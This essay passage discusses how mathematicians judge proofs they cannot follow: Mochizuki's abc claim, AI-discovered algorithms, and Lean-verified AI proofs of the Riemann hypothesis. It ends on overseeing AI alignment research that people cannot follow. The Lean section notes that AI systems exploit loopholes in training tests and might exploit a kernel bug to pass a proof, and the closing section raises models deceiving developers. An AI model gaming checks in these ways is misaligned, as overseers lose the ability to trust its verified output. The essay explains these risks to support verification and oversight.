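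Many geometers already knew Ricci flow, and Perelman had solved another well-known problem in 1994. An early part of his first paper also ruled out one troublesome kind of collapse, a result that specialists could check and use even if the rest failed. In terms of the formula, p and S were both high. Perelman lectured and answered questions in the United States in 2003. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott then wrote detailed notes, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of about 500 pages, with support from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a million dollars for a proof. Kleiner and Lott found mistakes and gaps, but they could repair all of them with Perelman's own methods. By 2006, less than four years after the first paper, three teams had written full accounts.

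### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Take whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, and let d be the product of the different primes that divide them. For 5 + 27 = 32, d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, slightly less than c. A much more extreme example is

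2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343

Here the second number is 3¹⁰ × 109 and the third is 23⁵, so d is only 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042. According to the conjecture, for any exponent larger than 1, c exceeds d raised to that exponent only finitely many times. A proof would settle many other questions about equations in whole numbers.

Mochizuki was a respected specialist in anabelian geometry, which tries to reconstruct number systems from their symmetries. He called his new framework inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. According to *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026), the IUT papers ran to about 500 pages and followed more than ten years of work. Readers also needed many of his earlier papers.

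Three months later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil objected to reports that he had proved the conjecture. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), she argued that anyone who claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work to understand it. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the proof is right.

Mochizuki declined to travel abroad to lecture, so others organized workshops, including one in Oxford in December 2015 and another in Kyoto the following July. He answered questions at the Oxford workshop by video. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who attended, wrote that the later talks had overwhelmed the audience with definitions and given hardly any examples of what they were for. Neither workshop produced a group of outside specialists who could explain the proof.

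Mochizuki describes the deadlock himself in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). He says mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until a clear summary gives them confidence in the theory. When he tells them the logic is simple, they reply that the abc conjecture can't possibly follow from anything so simple, and he then tells them to study the papers in detail.

Some people did study them, and several told Conrad that they had got stuck at the same place, the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. That is more worrying than general confusion, because readers who only lacked background would probably have got stuck in different places. Still, a correct step explained badly could have the same effect. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, was among those who could not follow the proof. In March of that year he and Jakob Stix, a specialist in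 anabelian geometry, spent most of a week discussing it with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They came away convinced that there was no proof, and explained why in a short report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*.

### The disputed step

Mochizuki illustrates the idea with two copies of an ordinary number system. He links each number x in the second copy to xᴺ in the first. If N is 2, then 3 is linked to 9 and 5 to 25. The link preserves multiplication, since 3 × 5 = 15 and 9 × 25 = 15², but not addition, since 3 + 5 = 8 and 9 + 25 is 34, not 8². The abc conjecture is about how addition and multiplication constrain each other, so Mochizuki wants to measure how much addition differs between the two copies.

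He measures the size of a number by its logarithm, which he calls its height. Because log(xᴺ) is N times log(x), the link turns a height of h into a height of Nh. Mochizuki argues that his theory can describe both quantities inside a "common container", on one scale, and that on this scale they differ by at most a small error E. In that case

Nh − h ≤ E, so h ≤ E / (N − 1)

In the actual theory, h is the height of an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) built from a, b and c. A good enough upper limit on h implies the abc conjecture. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper sets up the container, and Corollary 3.12 makes the comparison.

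Scholze and Stix objected that the two quantities are on different scales. A height of h in the second copy corresponds to Nh in the first because the link multiplies heights by N, just as 1 meter corresponds to 100 centimeters. This holds for every h, so it puts no limit on h. They argued that if you keep track of how the scales of all the copies match up, either the factor N drops out and the inequality becomes trivial, or the error E has to be so large that the inequality is useless.

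Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory until it no longer worked. In his view, they treated copies with the same structure as if they were one object, although the labels on the copies allow two incompatible versions of addition to exist side by side. They also left out his algorithms, which rebuild part of each copy from what the two have in common.

James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki and his colleagues at length, came to sympathize with the critics. In a comment on the physicist Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he compares using the labels to running the left side of a faulty line of code on one computer and the right side on another, so that no error message appears. In his analogy, Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer. According to Woit, Mochizuki denounced Boyd's account in his *Report on the Current Situation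 Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025).

Mochizuki has a fair point that refuting a simplified theory refutes the original only if the simplification left out nothing that matters. The two sides don't agree on when two copies count as the same, which resembles what Kuhn called incommensurability. But to limit h, Mochizuki eventually has to relate the copies by bringing h and Nh back to one scale, and outside specialists who know the neighboring mathematics well still can't see where he does it. That makes a real gap the more likely explanation.

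A commenter on Woit's post quotes a May 2025 report by Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona. Joshi says that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix's argument against it is wrong, and that his own work fills the gap. Woit replies that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that every expert he has asked is pessimistic about Joshi's proof.

### Journal publication and attempts at a formal proof

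In 2021 *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* published the four papers. Mochizuki works at that institute and was the journal's chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. The referees had years to study the proof and may have understood it. But the critics found no new explanation of Corollary 3.12 in the published version, and few people changed their minds.

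A formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, could settle the matter if Mochizuki is right. The mathematician Timothy Chow explains in another comment on Woit's post why it can't if Mochizuki is wrong. If people try to write the proof in Lean, the main language for this work, and fail, Mochizuki can blame their incompetence or the software. Nobody can formally prove that a person who claims to have a proof doesn't have one. The only formal refutation would be a disproof of the abc conjecture itself, and Chow doubts that anyone thinks one exists.

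Chow also saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the proof, but in April 2026 Mochizuki set out a five-stage plan to do so, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He reported that his group had written "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of this step, and that it recorded the logic in a way nobody could deny. The code wasn't yet detailed enough to release. It starts from an intermediate statement, labeled 3.11.5, that doesn't appear in the original papers. Even if the code is correct, it shows only that the corollary follows from 3.11.5. Critics can still ask whether 3.11.5 follows from Theorem 3.11, and Mochizuki's group was still working on that part.

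A separate group, Project LANA, has worked on the theory since the fall of 2023. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had earlier written a popular book introducing IUT to Japanese readers, so the project can't be called hostile. The group was still suspending judgment in July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They couldn't tell why two calculations of the same quantity must agree, as Mochizuki says they must, or how one of several possible outputs of his algorithm is matched with the input data. They didn't know whether the proof had a real gap or they had failed to understand it.

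LANA's verdict is neutral, but it counts somewhat against the proof. These readers were sympathetic, had nearly three years and access to the author, and still got stuck where the critics had.

The lack of a formal proof is also becoming stronger evidence against Mochizuki's proof as formalization gets easier. Chow thought formalizing a proof of abc might cost several million dollars. Kevin Buzzard reports in *FLT* (2026), on his Xena blog, that in September 2026 an Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. That exposition was already clear to specialists, whereas Mochizuki expects the disputed parts of IUT to need the most human work. If his group can write those parts out in full, software may soon be able to do much of the remaining formalization.

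### Signs that a framework is worth learning

Readers of de Branges and Perelman could check something valuable before they had learned the whole theory. Later they could explain each proof without its author's help and repair its gaps with his methods. Other people then used those methods to prove things the author hadn't. In 2012, Fernando Codá Marques used Perelman's techniques to show that any two positively curved (in a particular averaged sense) geometries on the same closed three-dimensional space can be deformed into each other. When many people apply a false argument to new problems, it usually contradicts something they know eventually.

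The abc proof does badly on these tests. A few mathematicians say they have learned IUT and have written surveys of it, but the surveys have not enabled outside specialists to follow Corollary 3.12. *Explicit estimates in inter-universal Teichmüller theory*, a later paper, has new results but is weak evidence. Mochizuki co-wrote it with Fesenko, one of his most prominent supporters, and it relies on the disputed corollary, so any mistake in the corollary carries over. Better evidence would be a result by someone outside the group that other mathematicians could confirm by standard methods.

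The rest of IUT may do better. Boyd says that several of Mochizuki's colleagues care little about abc and want to use his reconstruction algorithms elsewhere in anabelian geometry. For them S is high, so they can sensibly study the papers even if they think the abc proof is hopeless. If the algorithms prove useful, they will contribute to mathematics whether or not Corollary 3.12 is true.

These signs can mislead in both directions. Kurt Heegner's correct proof showed none of them for over a decade, because hardly anyone tried to learn the mathematics behind it. A framework can also be productive while its foundations are faulty. In the early twentieth century, Italian geometers trained several generations of students in a partly intuitive style of reasoning about curves and surfaces. The students found many deep results, most of them right, but the school also produced false theorems, and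 its members had increasing trouble telling the true ones from the false. Later mathematicians had to rebuild the subject on firmer foundations.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Mochizuki can at least answer questions, but if an AI system has a useful concept, people may have to extract it before they can learn it. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and was far stronger than any human.

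AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play it chose with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for directions in this space of numbers that consistently separated the two. They treated each direction as a possible concept. Many would be useless or already familiar to people, so they filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose better moves in new positions. To test for novelty, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games accounted for the concept.

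Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions. All four did better the second time, though by very different amounts. Each saw only a few dozen positions, so luck and practice may explain part of the improvement.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition or a proof. They could be confident that the moves were good because AlphaZero wins its games, which anyone can verify without understanding why it wins. Research in an unfamiliar framework often has no such test, so a person who learned to imitate an AI system's reasoning could pick up its mistakes as well. The experiment shows that experts can probably absorb some machine concepts, but it doesn't show that learning them would make experts good judges of the machine.

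### An AI's algorithm for 3SUM

Mathematicians had an easier time with a result from October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had come to assume that no method could get the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent was 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first improvement would save less than 2 percent of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because many other supposed limits on algorithms depended on the same assumptions.

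Claude discovered the algorithm, which multiplies two tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. The full product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Calculating those one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while calculating the whole product takes roughly N². The new algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. If D is small enough compared with N, it takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

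Researchers had already shown how to convert both 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into the table problem, to argue that it must be hard. Once Claude found a faster way to solve the table problem, the same conversions gave faster ways to solve the other two.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and derived further results. For example, they improved one shortest-path method, the first improvement to it in over two decades that didn't come from faster matrix multiplication. So they used someone else's idea to get results of their own, a test that outside readers of the abc proof haven't passed. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

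Their success is weaker evidence about unfamiliar frameworks than it seems, because the two authors were leading experts on exactly this subject and had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities. The ingredients were decades old, and they needed to learn only one new way of combining them, which took far less work than learning IUT. Human experts can probably absorb many AI discoveries of this kind if someone does the work. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao argued at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that if AI takes over much of the research, people will still have to check proofs, explain them and understand them.

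### The abc announcement of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and an unnamed colleague, relying heavily on Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and a long list of other famous results in number theory. He wrote that they had been looking for "the right definition", and once they found it, everything else was ready. He had unveiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks earlier.

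Alpöge had released no proofs by the next day. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, counted 41 Lean files that stated the results precisely but had the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. Readers could therefore check what Alpöge was claiming, but not whether it was true. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed this out and said he expected the proofs shortly. His expectation was reasonable, since the teams behind Lean had certified the Riemann proof a day after Alpöge announced it.

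鹭羽 reports that Alpöge gives an explicit constant K for which c is always less than K times d raised to a chosen exponent, which allows a small consequence test. If the exponent is 1.1, the extreme example above requires K to be at least 164, because 15,042 to the power 1.1 is about 39,400. A smaller K would refute the claim. Passing would be very weak evidence that the proof is right, because constants in such theorems are often so large that they would pass even if the proof were wrong.

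If one definition does settle so many separate problems, that is a strong sign the framework is valuable. But so far only Alpöge and his colleague have used it. He also wrote that Scholze and collaborators had certainly been the first to reach one item, a candidate for a kind of object number theorists had long wanted. If so, specialists outside Anthropic already understand part of the framework and can start reading with that part.

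Alpöge's proof of the abc conjecture would not show that Mochizuki's argument is valid, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4 as well. Each step of a proof has to be valid, even if the conclusion is already known to be true.

An independent proof of abc would only slightly raise the chance that Mochizuki's proof is valid, by ruling out the possibility that the conjecture is false. If the conjecture had a 95 percent chance of being true and his proof a 2 percent chance of being valid, the chance for his proof would rise to 2/95, or about 2.1 percent. To learn more, someone would have to go back to Corollary 3.12, as mathematicians went back to Heegner's paper after others had solved his problem. They might have less reason to do so, since they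 would already have the theorem. The new proof would also rule out a disproof of abc, the one formal refutation of Mochizuki's claim that Chow thought possible.

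## Computer-checked proofs that nobody yet understands

The Lean files that Alpöge released in December 2026 contain statements of theorems but no proofs. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. If Alpöge supplies the proofs, other mathematicians can use Lean to find out whether they are right before learning the framework behind them. Mathematicians reading an ordinary proof also hope to learn why the theorem is true, which a Lean check may not show them.

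### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement, which may be a single line of code, and a proof, which can run to millions of lines. The proof has to derive the statement from a few axioms using only fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step against those rules, regardless of whether a person, an AI or a blind search produced the proof. The judge has to read the statement and trust the kernel.

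Most statements use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts maintain. The placeholder "sorry" also lets people build on results that nobody has proved yet. The published lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. People could write "sorry" in place of its proof in Lean and still rigorously formalize results that depended on it. Lean tracks such assumptions, so a reader can list every assumption a theorem depends on.

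Lean accepts a wrong result only if its software is faulty or the statement doesn't mean what readers think. But it rejects a correct argument whenever a step is missing. Kurt Heegner's proof would have failed because of its gaps, and so would nearly every paper in a mathematics journal, since authors skip steps that specialists can fill in. A formal proof is therefore much stronger evidence that a result is right than the lack of one is that it's wrong.

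A formal proof can make a claim credible even when very few claims of its kind are right. Suppose one in 10,000 claimed proofs of a famous conjecture is right, and a full set of checks passes 99 percent of the right ones and one in a million of the wrong ones. A right proof is then 990,000 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a claim that passes is about 99 percent likely to be right. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and it is plausible only if somebody has done all the checks.

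### Buzzard's four questions

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before accepting a theorem because someone checked it in Lean. The questions matter most when an AI wrote the code.

**Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary language?** Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

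In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still compiles it because a statement can be well formed without being true, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

A slip that makes a theorem false does fairly little damage, since no proof will ever pass, but one that makes it too easy is more dangerous. If someone had typed the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2", no number would meet it, so the statement would be trivially true and a very short proof would pass.

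Reading the statement can be a lot of work. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to its statement. They include definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, because a mistake in one of the groups would usually make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable, but the proof offers less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

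**Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the work until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also sealed the code off from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

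A long proof file can change a definition and then prove a different theorem under the same name. A program called Comparator checks that the proved theorem is identical to a clean copy of the statement.

A proof may pass only because it exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean's creator published an account of one such bug in August 2026. AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in the tests that developers use to train them, so an AI looking for anything that passes might find a bug that no person would find by accident. Comparator has a "paranoid" mode that also runs the proof through other kernels.

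### Seventeen million lines

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines. There was no readable proof because, Alpöge explained, he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), and Alpöge thought it wrong to post something so unreadable.

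The note described the main ideas, but experts could not make sense of them. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* blog that "it reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge's training as a number theorist counted in his favor, but anyone screening for the warning signs of crank work would have flagged him for combining a famous problem, an incomprehensible sketch and praise for a chatbot that "flew, and danced, and sparkled".

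The statement, by contrast, was easy to read. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), the one behind Ramanujan's −1/12, where s can be any complex number except 1. The points where ζ is zero control how evenly the primes are spread. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

A number theorist can check that in a minute. The only oddity is that the statement excludes 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary one.

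The mathematician Andrew Sutherland's public log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Others ran their own checks, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | What it excluded |
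|---|---|
| Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement | A misstated hypothesis |
| Dozens of people compiled the code | Errors, missing files or a false report of success |
| Sutherland listed the axioms behind the theorem | A "sorry" or some other unproved assumption |
| He compared the Mathlib files with the official copies, byte by byte | Altered definitions in the library |
| Two programs matched the theorem against a clean copy of the statement | A different theorem under the same name |
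| Nanoda, an independently written kernel, went through the whole proof | A bug found only in Lean's own kernel |
| Two more checkers, con-leche and con-ron, went through it | A flaw in Lean's logic itself |
| The checkers worked on an exported data file | Malicious code that interferes with the checking |

Con-leche and con-ron are unusual because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. This matters because separately written kernels all follow Lean's rules and would share any mistake in those rules.

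These checks catch different failures, so a judge learns far more from them together than from repeating one check the same number of times. Dozens of successful compilations would not have exposed a kernel bug, because everyone was running the same kernel, just as two referees from one school can miss the same error.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an Anthropic product helped to test an Anthropic proof. The results came from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun. If anyone were relying on Claude's opinion instead, this overlap would be a serious problem.

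A correct proof can also fail a check at first even though the checker has found no error, as happened with two programs. An older version of con-leche didn't process the file because it couldn't handle one type of definition. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its default limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

By November 25 a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean's kernels and all the independent checkers accepted this version too.

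### Masullo's readable draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to related functions. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that Masullo had begun the work twelve years earlier and that his version covered a somewhat wider range of functions than Claude's. He had used no AI. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad, the number theorist who had attended the Oxford workshop on Mochizuki's theory, had been examining the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good".

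A judge without the framework would probably have preferred Masullo's proof. It was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a leading specialist had spent months on it and given extensive feedback. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) called Alpöge's proof "inscrutable" and planned to read Masullo's instead.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, found with the help of different AI models. According to IANS (2026), he said these problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof.

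The draft may still be repairable. Masullo and Conrad knew it had scattered gaps, and Masullo had planned to work on it for another year until Alpöge's announcement changed the timetable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself described the draft as far from ready. Perelman's proof had gaps too, and his readers filled them. An AI model's objection can be mistaken, so someone who follows the argument has to confirm it.

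Still, the more readable proof was, unusually, the less certain one. Masullo's remained in doubt after an expert had spent months reading it, while Alpöge's was certain after a day, although nobody had understood it. But because people could read Masullo's argument, those who wrote to Vakil could point to particular problems in it, which gave Masullo something to work on.

### Where a passing check misleads

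Anyone can write a file called "proof of the Riemann hypothesis" that Lean accepts. Suppose an author uses a placeholder definition in which "lies on the critical line" means "is a number" instead of "has real part 1/2". The theorem that every zero lies on the critical line then has a one-line proof, with no "sorry" and no extra axioms. An amateur working with a chatbot might never notice, since every name in the file looks right. Reading the definitions or comparing the theorem with Mathlib's statement exposes the problem.

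The location of the placeholder matters. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a critic said she had found a potentially fatal flaw in his proof. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale…*, recounts that the critic persisted after the certification and that accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread her claim. In her manuscript, she objected that certain objects in the code satisfied their conditions trivially. The manuscript prompted the audit *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026).

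That would ruin the result if Mathlib's statement relied on those conditions, but it doesn't. Inside a proof, a condition that everything satisfies is useless but harmless. Showing that an object satisfies it adds no information, so the remaining steps have to reach the conclusion without its help. If the kernel verifies those steps, the theorem stands. A layperson could not have followed this exchange in the code, but could have noticed that one side relied on checks that dozens of strangers had repeated.

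Sources describe the size of OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release differently. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) also counts 722 papers and puts the share with formal proofs at 42 percent. Quanta Magazine, as Torres summarizes it, counts 377 results. This number is most likely lower because many results take up more than one paper. Buzzard also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, fewer than the about 325 papers he says came with it, presumably because some of those papers share a theorem.

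For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. But a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" would have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

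That leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the right result. By mid-November nobody had systematically asked Buzzard's other questions about them, though he saw no reason to expect failures. The evidence so far is consistent with that, since none of the three papers OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had Lean code.

Sometimes the code proves a theorem but doesn't follow the argument in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, claiming that the equations for a moving fluid can break down after starting from a perfectly smooth flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code and finds that the two do not correspond.

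This matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the written proof, because the Lean check doesn't cover it, and the paper could contain a mistake that the code avoids. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the Lean statement is right and the code passes the other tests, a bad explanation doesn't make the theorem false.

A formal proof and the paper explaining it can differ without any intent to mislead. For *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), an AI system called AxiomProver wrote the formal proof, and then the human authors wrote a paper for people to read. They say the two don't resemble each other at first glance. Their theorem also assumes the abc conjecture, so Lean certified only that the conclusion follows if the conjecture is true.

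Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They compare it with the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Their result is a good reason not to trust an AI translator blindly, but it concerns arbitrary texts, and a judge usually needs to check only one statement. A person can compare Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis with a textbook's, and Alpöge had published no written proof that the code could contradict.

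### What mathematicians have gained

Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. With the certificate, mathematicians could immediately drop that assumption wherever Alpöge's theorem covers it, without having to understand his proof.

Whether they have gained much more depends on what a proof is for. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people have said of chess and Go. They quote Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved with Navier–Stokes, who compared the moment to Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov. If a proof is meant to establish that a theorem is true, the comparison is fair and the Riemann hypothesis is settled. If a proof is also supposed to give people understanding, an archive that nobody can read is only a partial success.

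Understanding a proof has practical benefits. Proofs of famous problems have often been valuable mainly for their methods. Marques, for example, used Perelman's techniques on another problem. A person with only the certificate knows that one statement is true, but someone who understands the argument may also be able to tell which other statements it would prove, or which part to try on a different problem.

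Terence Tao is concerned about that second kind of value. In September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct importance for predicting weather or climate, because engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well. People hoped that working on it would produce ideas for later problems. Tao feared a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

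In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results on November 20 by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. Alpöge and Buckmaster's new proof of breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations came second. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. A very early look suggested that it used the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. All three results had formal proofs in Lean, so the ranking does not reflect how sure anyone can be that they are right.

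Tao expected digesting the Riemann proof to take some time, though he noted that Alpöge could at least help. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson thought it would take years. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with three AI systems, and within two days it had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A reader who finishes it will know much better how the proof is organized but will still have to rely on Lean for its hardest parts.

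The lack of understanding may also, in some cases, last only weeks. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through it by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one called the implications "staggering". It would therefore be premature to conclude from the Riemann proof's first month that people can't understand it.

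The larger difficulty may be motivation. A mathematician who explains the Riemann proof will spend months or years on a theorem that everyone already accepts, and the usual rewards go to whoever proved it first. If the field now lacks understanding, departments and prize committees should give people more credit for understanding and explaining proofs. Some institutions already distinguish this work from producing proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand and how much of it an AI wrote.

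I would not hold back the certificate until the explanation is ready, though.

Someone who knows that a proof is right can study it without risking the effort on a wrong one. That risk has kept most mathematicians away from Mochizuki's papers. Certification raises p almost to 1 in the earlier formula for deciding whether to learn a framework.

### When the judge cannot read the statement

Lean worked so well for the Riemann hypothesis because number theorists had long agreed on what the hypothesis meant. All the unfamiliar concepts were in the proof, where the kernel could check how they were used.

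A theorem about the new concepts themselves is harder to judge. Its statement depends on the author's definitions, and Lean can't check whether those definitions capture what the author claims or whether the theorem matters. A judge has to learn the definitions before deciding either question. The classification of finite simple groups already comes close to this problem, with its 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, but specialists have known those groups for decades, while a framework that an AI invented last month would have no specialists to consult.

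A judge can sometimes get around this by asking for a consequence in familiar terms. If a new theory implies an old conjecture, Lean can check the whole proof from the axioms, including every step that uses the new concepts. A theory has almost no chance of passing this consequence test by luck, but passing establishes only the old conjecture. The rest of the theory may contain claims that nobody has formalized.

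Most of science has no such checker, and neither does most AI research outside mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recommends PhysLean, a project that brings physics into Lean. Such software can confirm that a prediction follows from a set of equations, but physicists still need experiments to learn whether the equations describe the world. Even if Lean had verified Jeffreys's calculation that Wegener's forces were too weak, geologists would still not have known whether the continents had moved.

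## Overseeing AI research that people cannot follow

AI companies already use AI systems for part of their research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. People can still follow most of that work. If AI systems come to rely on concepts that people lack, an overseer (the person or system that decides whether anyone may rely on an AI's output) will have to decide whether to accept work that people don't understand. Rejecting all of it will throw away useful work, perhaps including safety research that the next model needs, but accepting some of it may mean relying on arguments that are persuasive and wrong.

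Mathematicians avoided this dilemma when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because they could read the statement and have software check the proof. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model won't deceive its developers" for software to check.

### Why alignment proposals are hard to test

Researchers cannot safely run the obvious consequence test, which is to give a powerful model a real opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. They instead measure substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers test questions or whether a method works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model.

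*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such a judgment a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people's judgment about it is systematically flawed. Other sciences have the same problem but can often recover from it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity changed their minds, and the mistake did little harm. A mistaken belief that a model is safe could lead a company to release it, and the model might do great damage before anyone noticed the mistake.

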